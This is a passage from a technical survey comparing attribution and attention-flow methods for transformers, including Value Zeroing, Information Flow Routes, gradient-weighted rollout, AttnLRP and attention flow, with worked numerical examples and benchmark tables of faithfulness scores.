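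The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights don't change. The normalisation scale and the feed-forward sublayer's output do change, and no linear approximation is needed. If the output depended only on the example's two vectors, removing (4, 1) would nearly reverse its direction, from (3, 1) to (−1, 0), while removing (−1, 0) would barely turn it. The resulting shares are about 0.998 and 0.002, close to ALTI's 1 and 0, but they still show the second token's small effect.

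Mohebbi and colleagues deliberately keep the attention weights fixed. They argue that removing a token's whole hidden state would also change the queries and keys, so the test would no longer measure mixing under the original attention pattern. Because the weights stay fixed, the method misses tokens whose only effect is to draw attention away from others, such as the token in the earlier example with a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.

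Mohebbi and colleagues tested the scores on sentences such as "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", with the verb hidden. Only "pictures" determines whether the verb should be "do" or "does", and BERT chose correctly in 96 percent of such cases without further training. Vector lengths that included the residual connection and the first normalisation suggested that the model made little use of the deciding word, whereas Value Zeroing gave it a high score. This test provides better evidence than a heat map that looks sensible, because a model that is right this often must be using information from the deciding word. The test doesn't show that the scores are right about which layer or position the information passed through.

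Mohebbi and colleagues combine the layers with rollout to score input tokens for the whole model, but rollout fits these scores less well. Zeroing a position's own value vector leaves its residual connection unchanged, so the score on a vertical edge measures only what the position gains by attending to itself and omits the content that the residual connection preserves. Unless the calculation adds a residual term, rollout will overestimate how much the layers mix tokens. The method also stops before the classifier, so it can't separate evidence for one class from evidence for another.

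### Keeping only the strongest routes

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) uses edge scores to find the part of the graph that matters for a prediction. Each position has two nodes per layer, one after the attention sublayer and one after the feed-forward sublayer. Residual connections and feed-forward sublayers have their own edges, separate from the attention edges between positions.

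Every node is then a sum of the vectors that arrive along its edges, and ALTI's formula gives each vector a share of that sum. Information Flow Routes (Ferrando and Voita) scores the vector from each head separately, then adds up the scores of the heads that join the same two positions. This shows which heads matter, but opposing vectors from different heads may no longer cancel. If two heads bring (2, 0) and (−2, 0) from the same token to a node whose total is (3, 1), ALTI adds the vectors first and gives the token a score of zero. Information Flow Routes gives the first vector a positive score and the second a score of zero, so the token's score is positive.

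The pruning starts at the top node of the readout position and works downwards:

1. Keep every incoming edge whose score is above a chosen threshold.
2. Move to the nodes at the lower ends of those edges.
3. Repeat until no edges remain to check.

In the three-token example, the adjusted weights on the edges into the readout are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. With a threshold of 0.25, only the edge from hidden state 3 remains. That hidden state draws on tokens 2 and 3 with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, so both tokens stay in the graph. Token 1 disappears, although rollout gives it a score of 0.24. With a threshold of 0.15, all three tokens stay.

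Ferrando and Voita use thresholds between 0.01 and 0.04, low enough to keep many edges, but the same problem can arise. If fifty edges each supply 2 percent of a node, a threshold of 0.04 removes all of them. A chain of three edges with scores of 0.05 passes that threshold, although the product of its scores is only about 0.0001. The threshold applies to an edge's share of the next node, not to its share of the prediction.

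Feed-forward sublayers also tend to score higher than individual heads. Ferrando and Voita attribute this partly to the method splitting attention into many small vectors while leaving each feed-forward sublayer whole. The graph can therefore show that a feed-forward sublayer mattered, but not which token's content it was processing. The procedure starts from the final hidden state instead of a particular output word, so it doesn't distinguish evidence for that word from evidence against it.

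Earlier researchers had intervened on GPT-2 Small to find heads important for two tasks. The routes for those tasks contained many of the same heads, as well as some that the earlier work had not identified. These additional heads were active whether or not the prompt required the task, and so were some of the heads identified earlier, such as those that attend to the previous token.

*Harmonic Circuit* builds on this method. Like ALTI, it adds up the vectors from all the heads for each source before scoring them. It then chooses edges with a procedure called Auto-Emergence instead of a threshold. The procedure starts at the readout position and repeatedly selects the strongest available edge from another position, adding the edges that feed that source in lower layers to the candidates, until it has reached every token.

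Every token therefore enters the graph, and tokens are ranked by the order in which they enter. The selected edges made up less than 6 percent of the edges between positions. Cutting them removed most of the models' ability to predict the last chord of a musical phrase, while cutting the same number of random edges had little effect. But most random edges probably carry little content, so edges with large attention weights would have been a stricter comparison.

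### What the routes show in Llama 2

Ferrando and Voita used their edge scores to study how Llama 2-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, processes 1,000 sentences of web text. Some kinds of head were important almost regardless of the text. Nearly all the heads that take most of their content from the previous token were by far the most important in their layers. Other heads, found in the lower layers, join the pieces of a word split into several tokens. They were important for the later pieces of a word and nearly inactive for the first.

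The routes also depended on the type of word. When Ferrando and Voita grouped positions by which heads and feed-forward sublayers mattered, function words such as prepositions formed clusters by part of speech, while nouns, verbs and other content words largely mixed together. The patterns depended more on the current token than on the next one, which the model has to predict.

One unusual cluster contained 826 positions, and 823 of them were the first full stop in a text. In most layers, neither attention nor the feed-forward sublayers contributed much to these positions, so their hidden states passed upwards through the residual connection nearly unchanged. For later tokens, the full stop played much the same role as the marker at the beginning of the text, which suggests it acts as an attention sink. This happened even when the full stop didn't end a sentence, as in "St. Thomas".

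Other heads were specialised. Ferrando and Voita compared web text with computer code, arithmetic and sentences in several languages. The most important heads for addition were among the least important for ordinary web text, and code and non-English text each had a different set of important heads. Addition and subtraction mostly shared heads, but a few were active for only one of them. The study found heads for non-English text in general but none specific to a single language.

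Ferrando and Voita also examined the matrices of some of these heads to see which words their outputs promote. One head that was important for code promoted words such as "iOS", "Xcode" and "iPhone". This check doesn't use the edge scores, so it is independent evidence that the head is specialised. But these experiments didn't switch off any heads in Llama 2. They show which heads wrote a large share of a hidden state, and the model's predictions may not depend on all of them.

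### Cost and coverage

| Method | Feed-forward sublayer | Classifier | How it combines layers | Computation for $n$ tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobEnc | Only its effect on the normalisation scale | No | Rollout | One model run, plus one vector per pair of positions in each layer |
| ALTI | No | No | Rollout | About the same as GlobEnc |
| DecompX | Yes, with a linear approximation | Yes | Carries vectors | About $n$ times a model run |
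| Value Zeroing | Yes, computed again | No | Rollout | About $n$ times a model run |
| Information Flow Routes | As a single edge per position | No | Keeps edges above a threshold | One model run, plus one vector per head and pair of positions |

GlobEnc and its simpler variants took 5 seconds to process 256 short texts on one graphics card. Computing gradient-based maps for the same texts took about two hours, but those maps contain derivatives between all pairs of hidden states in neighbouring layers. An ordinary gradient attribution for one prediction needs far less computation.

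DecompX needs much more memory because it stores a vector for every combination of position and input token. For a 512-token text in BERT-base, it stores about 201 million numbers per layer, compared with 393,000 in an ordinary run. Modarressi and colleagues write that they lacked the resources to test it on GPT-2 and T5. Value Zeroing needs less memory because it can remove one token at a time, but it has to repeat each layer once per token. A 58-token text in a 12-layer model requires 696 layer computations instead of 12.

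Information Flow Routes processed 50 prompts in 5 seconds. Ferrando and Voita compare this with a reported 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated method that tests connections by intervening on them. Information Flow Routes is faster because it doesn't intervene, so the two methods provide different kinds of evidence.

All five methods give a low score to an attention sink whose value vector is close to zero, however much weight it receives. This corrects one of the worst errors of plain rollout. But none of them account for how the queries and keys set the attention weights, so a token gets no credit for directing attention to another.

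## How do gradient-based methods differ, and can they be combined with the graph?

A gradient measures how a chosen output of the model, such as the score for "negative review", responds to a small change in the network. An attention graph estimates how attention could have carried content from the input to the readout, regardless of what the model predicted. Because a gradient is computed for one output, it differs between classes and can be negative. Several methods try to give the attention graph these two properties by multiplying its edge weights by gradients.

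### Gradient times input

In a text model, the gradient of a class score with respect to a token is a vector, with one derivative for each entry of the token's input vector. The gradient's length measures how sensitive the score is to the token. Another measure, called gradient times input, is the dot product of the gradient and the input vector, which can be positive or negative.

*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) justifies multiplying the gradient by the input through an analogy with linear models. If a linear model's score is $3x_1 - 2x_2$ and the input is (1, 4), the two features contribute 3 and −8. A deep network has no fixed coefficients, so the gradient takes their place.

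A gradient describes the network only near the current input. To show why this is a problem, Sundararajan and colleagues use the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input, even though the whole output is due to $x$, the only input.

### Integrated gradients

Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a path instead of taking it at one point. The path is a straight line from a baseline $x'$, which stands for the absence of information, to the actual input $x$:

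$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. Its average is 0.5, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. The calculation takes 20 to 300 gradient evaluations.

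The scores depend on the baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black picture for images and a vector of zeros for text. A point halfway between the zero vector and the vector for "tedious" usually isn't the vector of any word, so some of the gradients come from inputs unlike anything the model saw in training.

The attributions also depend on the path from the baseline to the input. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller number all along the straight line. The Shapley value gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these results somewhat subjective. They prove that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. However, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that such proofs fix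 the class of methods in advance, so integrated gradients still rest on assumptions.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the chosen output score and divides it up backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input. The shares are called relevance. In a linear layer with weights $W$, input $i$ receives relevance in proportion to what it contributed to each unit $j$:

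$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k W_{kj} + \varepsilon}\, R_j$$

The small number $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. If two inputs contribute 3 and −1 to a unit with a relevance of 2, they receive relevances of 3 and −1. The total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, a property called conservation.

In LRP, an activation function passes its relevance on unchanged. This divides a feed-forward unit in the same way as DecompX's straight line through the origin, except in how biases are treated. But DecompX works forwards and scores all classes together, while LRP works backwards from one class and doesn't have to store a vector for every input token.

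Individual relevance values can be very large even when their total is conserved. If a residual connection adds 1,000 and −999 to give 1, and the sum has a relevance of 1, the two parts receive relevances of 1,000 and −999. Chefer and colleagues describe this instability and add a rescaling step to control it. Here, rescaling gives each part a relevance of about 0.5, so the part that opposed the sum now appears to support it.

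### One attention head, several correct answers

The earlier example of a head with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on the values 0 and 5 shows how much the choice of gradient matters. Its output is 0.5.

| Quantity | Token 1 | Token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient with respect to the value | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Gradient times value | 0 | 0.5 |
| Gradient with respect to the attention weight | 0 | 5 |
| Gradient with respect to the score before softmax | −0.45 | 0.45 |

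The first row matches the attention weights. Raising token 1's value from 0 to 1 would raise the output by 0.9, and the same change to token 2 would raise it by only 0.1. So within a single head, an attention weight is a gradient. It measures how sensitive the output is to a value, and is misleading only if someone reads it as the amount the value contributed. The second row, gradient times value, gives that amount.

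The gradients with respect to the weights are just the values, because adding a little weight to a token adds that much of its value. This treats the weights as independent, although softmax forces them to sum to 1. The last row takes this constraint into account. If $s_j$ is the attention score of token $j$ and $o$ is the output, then

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(v_j - o),$$

which gives 0.9 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.45 and 0.1 × (5 − 0.5) = 0.45. A higher score for token 1 lowers the output because its value is below the current average. The two gradients sum to zero because adding the same amount to both scores leaves the weights unchanged.

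All four rows are correct, and they differ because each describes a different change. They hold only for small changes. Lowering token 1's score by 1 raises the output by 0.66, not 0.45, and removing the token raises it by 4.5.

The gradient with respect to a token's whole input vector combines the token's effects on the values and on the attention weights, so it can reflect that the token drew attention away from another.

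### Weighting the edges by gradients

Multiplying each attention weight by its own gradient gives 0.9 × 0 = 0 and 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, the same as gradient times value. This holds for any head. If $g$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the head's output, then

$$A_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial A_j} = A_j\,(g \cdot v_j) = g \cdot (A_j v_j).$$

The product therefore accounts for the value vector, which the attention weight leaves out, including its direction relative to the chosen class. An attention sink with a very short value vector has a product close to zero. For a class whose score falls when the head's output rises, the 0.5 becomes −0.5.

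Chefer and colleagues were early to build this idea into rollout. Their method has four steps:

1. Propagate relevance from the chosen class back through the network, so that every attention weight receives some.
2. Multiply each weight's relevance by its gradient for the same class.
3. Set negative products to zero and average over the heads.
4. Add the identity matrix for the residual connection and multiply the layers together, as in rollout.

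An earlier use of LRP, in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019), scored the heads of a transformer but stopped before reaching the input tokens.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that step 2 roughly squares the relevance. If the relevance of a weight is roughly the weight times its gradient, multiplying by the gradient again squares it. An edge with the same weight as another but ten times the gradient would then count a hundred times as much.

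In a later paper, Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, replace the relevance with the attention weight itself:

$$\bar{A} = \mathrm{mean}_h\bigl[\max(0,\; \nabla A^h \odot A^h)\bigr], \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{A} R$$

Here $\nabla A^h$ contains the gradients of the class score with respect to the weights of head $h$, and $R$ starts as the identity matrix. The update is the same as multiplying $R$ by $I + \bar{A}$. This version needs only the attention weights and an ordinary gradient calculation, so it doesn't require a special propagation rule for every kind of layer.

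The method also works when one set of tokens attends to another, as in models that combine text and images. It then keeps separate matrices for text to text, image to image, text to image and image to text. The last two start at zero because no information has passed between text and image yet. In an object detector with an encoder and a decoder, each row of the resulting matrix shows which parts of the image mattered for one detected object.

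A transformer can also produce class-specific attention maps without gradients. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) describes MCTformer, an image model with several class tokens whose attention to the image patches differs by class. This requires a model designed with such tokens, whereas gradients are available for almost any trained transformer.

### What the positive products leave out

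A simplified version of the three-token example shows the later method's advantages and drawbacks. Each hidden state is a single number, heads pass these numbers on unchanged, and the model has residual connections but no normalisation or feed-forward sublayers. The attention weights are fixed, and the three tokens have the values 1, −1 and 1, which gives a readout of 1.28. This is the score for class A, and its negative is the score for class B.

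| Calculation | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout, either class | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input, class A | 0.96 | −1.36 | 1.68 |
| Gradient times input, class B | −0.96 | 1.36 | −1.68 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout, class A | 0.84 | 0 | 1.72 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout, class B | 0 | 1.09 | 1.00 |

The gradients for class A are 0.96, 1.36 and 1.68, four times the rollout scores. Rollout is therefore the gradient of a very simple model, up to a constant factor. It leaves out the tokens' own values, so it can't show that token 2 lowers the score.

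Gradient-weighted rollout separates the classes, giving token 2 a score of zero for class A and the highest score for class B. But a score of zero could mean that a token opposes class A or that it has no effect on it. Achtibat and colleagues also criticize the method for ignoring counteracting evidence. Running it again on the negative of the class score would recover some of that evidence.

Removing negative edges can also remove support for a class. Hidden state 2 is negative overall because it contains more of token 2 than of token 1, so its edge to the readout has a negative product for class A. Setting that edge to zero also removes the 0.24 that token 1 contributed through it.

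Token 3 is the strongest evidence against class B, yet its score for that class is 1.00. The whole score comes from the identity matrix, which gives the token where the output is read a score of 1 before any attention is added. In a BERT classifier that token is CLS, whose score Chefer and colleagues discard, but in a language model it may be an ordinary word.

Despite these drawbacks, removing the negatives prevents heads from cancelling each other out. If one head has a product of 0.5 and another has −0.5, their average is 0, and the edge disappears although both heads used it. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023) gives this as the motivation for Grad-SAM, which multiplies attention weights by the positive part of their gradients and averages over all heads and layers.

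The size of the gradients causes a separate problem. For two layers, the product of the adjusted matrices is

$$(I + \bar{A}^{(2)})(I + \bar{A}^{(1)}) = I + \bar{A}^{(2)} + \bar{A}^{(1)} + \bar{A}^{(2)}\bar{A}^{(1)}.$$

Only the last term follows content through two attention steps. If the rows of each $\bar{A}$ sum to about 0.01, this term is about a hundredth the size of the two before it. The scores then come almost entirely from adding up the readout's row in each layer. This treats the hidden state at position 3 as if it always belonged to token 3, an assumption the attention graph was meant to avoid.

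Chefer and colleagues note that gradients typically make these entries smaller, and they rescale the rows to sum to 1 when a model combines text and images, but not when it uses only self-attention. Without this rescaling, the balance between attention and the residual connection depends on the scale of the class score, so multiplying every class score by 10 could change the heat map without changing the model's prediction.

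### Gradients as capacities

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht apply the same idea to attention flow. Their method, Generalized Attention Flow, offers three kinds of edge capacity, each averaged over the heads:

- AF uses the attention weights.
- GF uses the positive part of their gradients.
- AGF uses the positive part of the weights multiplied by their gradients.

In the two-token head, these give (0.9, 0.1), (0, 5) and (0, 0.5). GF can assign a large capacity to an edge that carried almost nothing, because the gradient measures the effect of adding attention, not the amount already there. AGF requires both a sizeable weight and a favourable effect on the class. All three then go through the log-barrier calculation that makes the joint flow unique.

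With GF and AGF, the flow also depends on the readout. In a classifier that uses only the CLS position, the last layer's attention at any other position does not affect the prediction, so its gradient is zero and no flow can pass through that position in that layer. With AF, the flow can end at any final position.

A capacity can't be negative, so a flow network can't represent evidence against a class. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht also define the capacities without extra weight for the residual connection. In the simplified example, the AGF maximum flow for class A is 0.32 from token 1 and 0.16 from token 3, whereas gradient times input ranks token 3 higher. Most of token 3's influence reaches the readout through residual connections, which have no edges in this network.

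### Methods that keep the sign

AttCAT, which Qiang and colleagues introduced in 2022, combines hidden states, their gradients and the attention weights. According to *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation*, it uses the direction of the gradients to separate tokens that raise the output from tokens that lower it. In the negative film review, "beautiful" could therefore get a negative score, whereas gradient-weighted rollout would give it zero. But in an upper layer, the score applies to a position, and only indirectly to the input token at that position.

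*Contrast-CAT* (2025) adds a reference input to this kind of score. It subtracts the hidden states of another input, one that barely activates the target class, from those of the actual input, then weights the difference by gradients and attention. The subtraction removes activity that has little to do with the class, which is similar to the purpose of the baseline in integrated gradients.

With AttnLRP, Achtibat and colleagues extend relevance propagation to the whole transformer. They treat the network as a layered graph whose nodes are individual neurons. Summing the relevance of all entries in a hidden state gives one signed number for the corresponding node of an attention graph, without reducing any edge to an attention weight.

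The method needs rules for three operations that ordinary LRP handles badly. Normalisation passes relevance through unchanged, which amounts to holding the scale fixed. A product of two numbers gives half of its relevance to each. For softmax, score $s_i$ with weight $A_i$ receives

$$R_{s_i} = s_i\Bigl(R_{A_i} - A_i \sum_j R_{A_j}\Bigr).$$

Suppose the output of the two-token head has a relevance of 0.5. Token 2's value and attention weight each receive 0.25. If the scores are about 2.2 and 0, the attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1. The softmax rule then gives token 1's score a relevance of about −0.5 and token 2's score a relevance of 0. The method divides the −0.5 equally between the query and token 1's key, so token 1 receives about −0.25 for drawing attention away from token 2, even though token 1's value is zero.

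The relevance on the values and scores now adds up to −0.25 instead of 0.5. Achtibat and colleagues assign the remainder to a hidden bias, because softmax returns positive weights even when every score is zero. The result also depends on measuring scores from zero. Scores of 0 and −2.2 would produce the same weights and output, but the rule would assign the −0.5 to token 2's score.

An older variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants, so it doesn't need the softmax rule. It gives token 2's value the full 0.5, as gradient times value does, and gives token 1 nothing for its effect on the weights.

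AttnLRP takes little more computation than an ordinary gradient calculation. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) expresses this type of LRP as gradient times input, with changed derivative rules for a few operations. But with those changes, the method loses a useful property of true gradients, which are the same for any two networks that return the same output for every input, however their calculations are arranged. Sundararajan and colleagues call this property implementation invariance and argue that every attribution method should have it.

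*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that AttnLRP's product rule violates implementation invariance, the requirement that networks computing the same function get the same attributions. Take the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the rule assigns 6 to the 2, 6 to the 3 and 12 to the 4. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they get 12, 6 and 6. In both cases, setting any one of the three numbers to zero would lower the output by 24. Splitting the product equally would assign 8 to each number, but that requires recognising the whole product as one operation.

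You et al. also trained an attention model without softmax and computed its matrix products in both orders. The outputs were identical, but the two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79. A standard transformer applies softmax between the two products, so they can't be regrouped this way. A similar problem could still arise with tools such as DynamicLRP, from *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025), which assigns its rules to basic tensor operations instead of whole layers. Programmers can often write the same layer as different sequences of operations, and the scores could depend on which sequence they use.

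## Which method identifies the important input tokens better?

No method comes first in every test. On text, plain attention rollout usually does worse than methods that measure what travels along each edge or weight the edges by gradients. ALTI scores contributions by their closeness to the output, and AGF is attention flow with gradient-weighted capacities. Each came first in a comparison by its own developers, but neither comparison included the other method. Results also vary with the model, the task and how researchers remove tokens. For example, integrated gradients was among the better methods in two studies and came last in a third.

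### How the tests work

Researchers can't directly observe which tokens a model used, so they remove tokens and measure how the output changes. The simplest test, leave-one-out, removes one token at a time and takes the change in the output as that token's importance. Abnar and Zuidema use a version called blank-out, which replaces each token in turn with a placeholder for unknown words and records the effect on the probability of the correct class. They then compute the rank correlation between these effects and a method's scores. The correlation is 1 if both put the tokens in the same order, around 0 if the orders are unrelated, and −1 if the orders are reversed.

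Other tests remove several tokens at once. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the top-ranked tokens are removed. Sufficiency is the drop when only those tokens remain. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.95 to a ten-word review being negative. The probability falls to 0.40 without the two top-ranked words, and to 0.90 with only those two words. Comprehensiveness is then 0.55 and sufficiency is 0.05, which is a good result because comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low.

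*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, the paper that introduced ALTI, averages these drops over several cut-offs:

$$\text{Comp} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k \in B}\bigl[f(x) - f(x \setminus r_k)\bigr], \qquad \text{Suff} = \frac{1}{|B|+1}\sum_{k \in B}\bigl[f(x) - f(r_k)\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the probability of the predicted class, $r_k$ contains the top $k$ percent of tokens, and $B$ is the set {0, 5, 10, 20, 50}. Removing 0 percent of the tokens changes nothing, so at most four terms contribute to comprehensiveness. The formula divides by six, so the highest possible value is about 0.67.

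The area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) follows the same idea. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht mask the top 10 percent of tokens, then the top 20 percent, and so on up to 90 percent, and average the drop in probability over all texts and cut-offs. They also mask the lowest-ranked tokens first, in which case a good ranking should produce a small drop.

The second measure, log-odds, averages the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. It gives near-total losses much more weight than AOPC does. A fall from 0.9 to 0.009 counts about twice as much as a fall from 0.9 to 0.45 in AOPC, but almost seven times as much in log-odds.

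### The first test of rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on 2,000 sentences with their six-layer verb-number model. The table shows the average rank correlations between their scores for CLS at a given layer and two references, blank-out and input gradients.

| Method | Blank-out, layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Gradients, layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
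| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 | 0.53 | −0.06 | 0.46 |
| Attention rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| Attention flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.61 |

In the last layer, both graph methods agree with blank-out far better than raw attention does. But raw attention from layer 1, which needs no graph, reaches 0.69, so using the first layer alone would have worked nearly as well on this task as combining all six. First-layer attention agrees with gradients about as well as rollout does, but less well than flow.

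The drop from 0.69 to 0.32 in layer 1 reveals a weakness in the test. At that layer, rollout and flow differ from raw attention only by the residual adjustment, which moves CLS to the top of the ranking and leaves the order of the other tokens unchanged. The change in CLS's position must therefore account for the whole drop. That is quite possible in a short text, since moving the lowest-ranked of 12 tokens to first place lowers a correlation of 1 to 0.54.

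Some of rollout's improvement with depth may have the same cause. The residual connections alone assign half of the total score to CLS after one layer, but only 1/64 after six. As CLS falls in the ranking, the correlation can rise even if the words are ranked no better relative to each other. Leaving CLS out of the correlation would have separated this effect from any real improvement in how the words are ranked.

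Abnar and Zuidema conclude that flow is more reliable than rollout. The gradient results support this, and flow reaches a correlation of 0.70 with blank-out by layer 3, while rollout doesn't reach it until layer 5. But in the last layer, the two are nearly equal on blank-out. Results for individual sentences varied widely, with a spread of about 0.2 to 0.3 around most of the averages for rollout and flow.

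The examples in the paper are mixed as well. In "the article on NNP large systems", where NNP stands in for a proper noun, the model correctly predicts a singular verb. Both methods give high scores to "article", which determines the answer, and to "systems", which wrongly suggests a plural verb. Neither method gives scores a sign that could distinguish these two roles. In "Mary convinced John of [his or her] love", only attention flow agreed with the pronoun that BERT preferred, but one sentence is not enough evidence for choosing a method.

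The result also did not hold on another task. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, was trained to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences. No method's correlation with gradients exceeded 0.14 at any of the layers Abnar and Zuidema report. In the last layer, the correlation was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. These differences could be due to chance, given 100 examples and a spread of about 0.2.

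### ALTI against gradients

The ALTI comparison covers three sentiment datasets and the task of choosing a singular or plural verb. SST-2 contains short sentences from film reviews, IMDB contains whole film reviews, and Yelp contains reviews of businesses. Each cell gives comprehensiveness, then sufficiency, for BERT.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp | Verb number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.074 / 0.270 | 0.090 / 0.185 | 0.076 / 0.102 | 0.108 / 0.292 |
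| GlobEnc | 0.174 / 0.125 | 0.207 / 0.117 | 0.118 / 0.053 | 0.251 / 0.178 |
| Gradient length | 0.204 / 0.076 | 0.192 / 0.052 | 0.083 / 0.101 | 0.284 / 0.145 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.223 / 0.084 | 0.214 / 0.060 | 0.111 / 0.024 | 0.315 / 0.171 |
| ALTI | 0.317 / 0.044 | 0.308 / 0.031 | 0.255 / 0.022 | 0.372 / 0.088 |

ALTI has the best scores in every column, although another version of integrated gradients ties with it on sufficiency for Yelp. ALTI also does best on SST-2 with RoBERTa and DistilBERT. Rollout has the lowest comprehensiveness everywhere, even on verb number, where it had agreed so well with blank-out. Both studies used sentences from the same dataset, but Abnar and Zuidema trained a small model from scratch, while the later study used a pretrained BERT. BERT's attention sinks may explain part of the difference, since rollout counts the weight on separators in full.

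According to the paper, ALTI's comprehensiveness is on average 58 percent higher than that of integrated gradients. Yelp raises that average considerably, because ALTI's score there is more than twice as high. On the other three datasets, the average advantage is about 35 percent. The paper gives two values for ALTI's comprehensiveness on Yelp, 0.255 in the main comparison and 0.221 in a later one. With the lower value, the average advantage across all four datasets would be about 51 percent.

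A separate experiment changes only the edge score and keeps the calculation that combines the layers the same. On SST-2, multiplying vector lengths across the layers of BERT gives a comprehensiveness of 0.134. Replacing length with distance to the output raises this to 0.300, and switching from the L2 norm to the L1 norm raises it to 0.317. Rollout's poor results therefore come largely from the attention weights it multiplies rather than from the multiplication.

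The gradient methods may have been at a disadvantage because the researchers discarded the sign of the scores. For each token, they used the length of the gradient or integrated gradient, or, in one variant of gradient times input, an average of absolute values. In a negative review, the word "beautiful" can then rank near the top because it strongly affects the prediction, but removing it makes the model more certain of the negative label, which lowers comprehensiveness. ALTI doesn't distinguish tokens that support a class from tokens that oppose it either, so the comparison is fair between the versions tested, but it doesn't show how well gradient methods would do with their signs intact.

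The same paper reports that ALTI's explanations are more robust than those of the gradient methods. The researchers applied each method to ten BERT models that differed only in their random starting weights, and ALTI's rankings varied less between models. But this doesn't show that ALTI is more faithful, because a method that always highlighted the longest word in a text would be perfectly robust on this test. Models with different weights may also reach the same prediction in different ways, and a faithful method should then give different scores.

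### The attention flow benchmark

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht compared their three versions of attention flow with many other methods. Besides SST-2, IMDB and Yelp, they used Amazon product reviews and AG News, a collection of news stories sorted by topic. The table shows AOPC for the main methods. Higher is better except in the second column, where lower is better because the lowest-ranked tokens are masked first.

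| Method | SST-2 | SST-2, lowest first | IMDB | Yelp | Amazon | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | 0.322 | 0.221 | 0.354 | 0.260 | 0.304 | 0.249 |
| Raw attention | 0.348 | 0.184 | 0.329 | 0.383 | 0.353 | 0.301 |
| Attention flow (AF) | 0.371 | 0.199 | 0.313 | 0.398 | 0.388 | 0.352 |
| Partial LRP | 0.371 | 0.163 | 0.323 | 0.443 | 0.384 | 0.356 |
| GlobEnc | 0.373 | 0.175 | 0.330 | 0.388 | 0.367 | 0.373 |
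| DecompX | 0.396 | 0.161 | 0.343 | 0.401 | 0.391 | 0.396 |
| Chefer and colleagues, 2020 | 0.399 | 0.148 | 0.355 | 0.411 | 0.375 | 0.377 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.401 | 0.150 | 0.350 | 0.409 | 0.434 | 0.393 |
| AttCAT | 0.405 | 0.143 | 0.371 | 0.431 | 0.427 | 0.387 |
| Gradient-weighted flow (AGF) | 0.427 | 0.084 | 0.498 | 0.429 | 0.439 | 0.398 |

Rollout scores below raw attention on four of the five datasets, the reverse of what Abnar and Zuidema found. On SST-2, masking the tokens that rollout ranks lowest does about two thirds as much damage as masking those it ranks highest, so its ranking barely separates important tokens from unimportant ones. With AGF, masking the lowest-ranked tokens does one fifth as much damage as masking the highest-ranked ones.

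Plain attention flow does better than raw attention on every dataset except IMDB. It differs slightly from the method that Abnar and Zuidema tested, because it computes one flow for all tokens with the log barrier and leaves out the extra weight for the residual connection. DecompX, which carries whole vectors through the network, beats GlobEnc on every dataset but beats integrated gradients only on AG News, by 0.003.

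AGF leads on four datasets, beating the best method outside its own family by 0.127 on IMDB, 0.022 on SST-2, 0.005 on Amazon and 0.002 on AG News. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht report that the differences are statistically significant, but a difference of 0.002 in average probability is of little practical use. On Yelp, AttCAT and an early version of LRP both score higher than AGF. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht suggest slang and typing errors as the likely cause, but every method had to rank the same slang and errors.

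One result for plain attention flow is probably a mistake. On the Amazon dataset, masking the highest-ranked tokens gives an AOPC of 0.388 and a log-odds score of −1.923, and masking the lowest-ranked tokens gives the same values. No other method has an AOPC above 0.174 when the lowest-ranked tokens are masked. The preprint and the published version both contain the duplicate, so it is unclear which entry is right, if either is.

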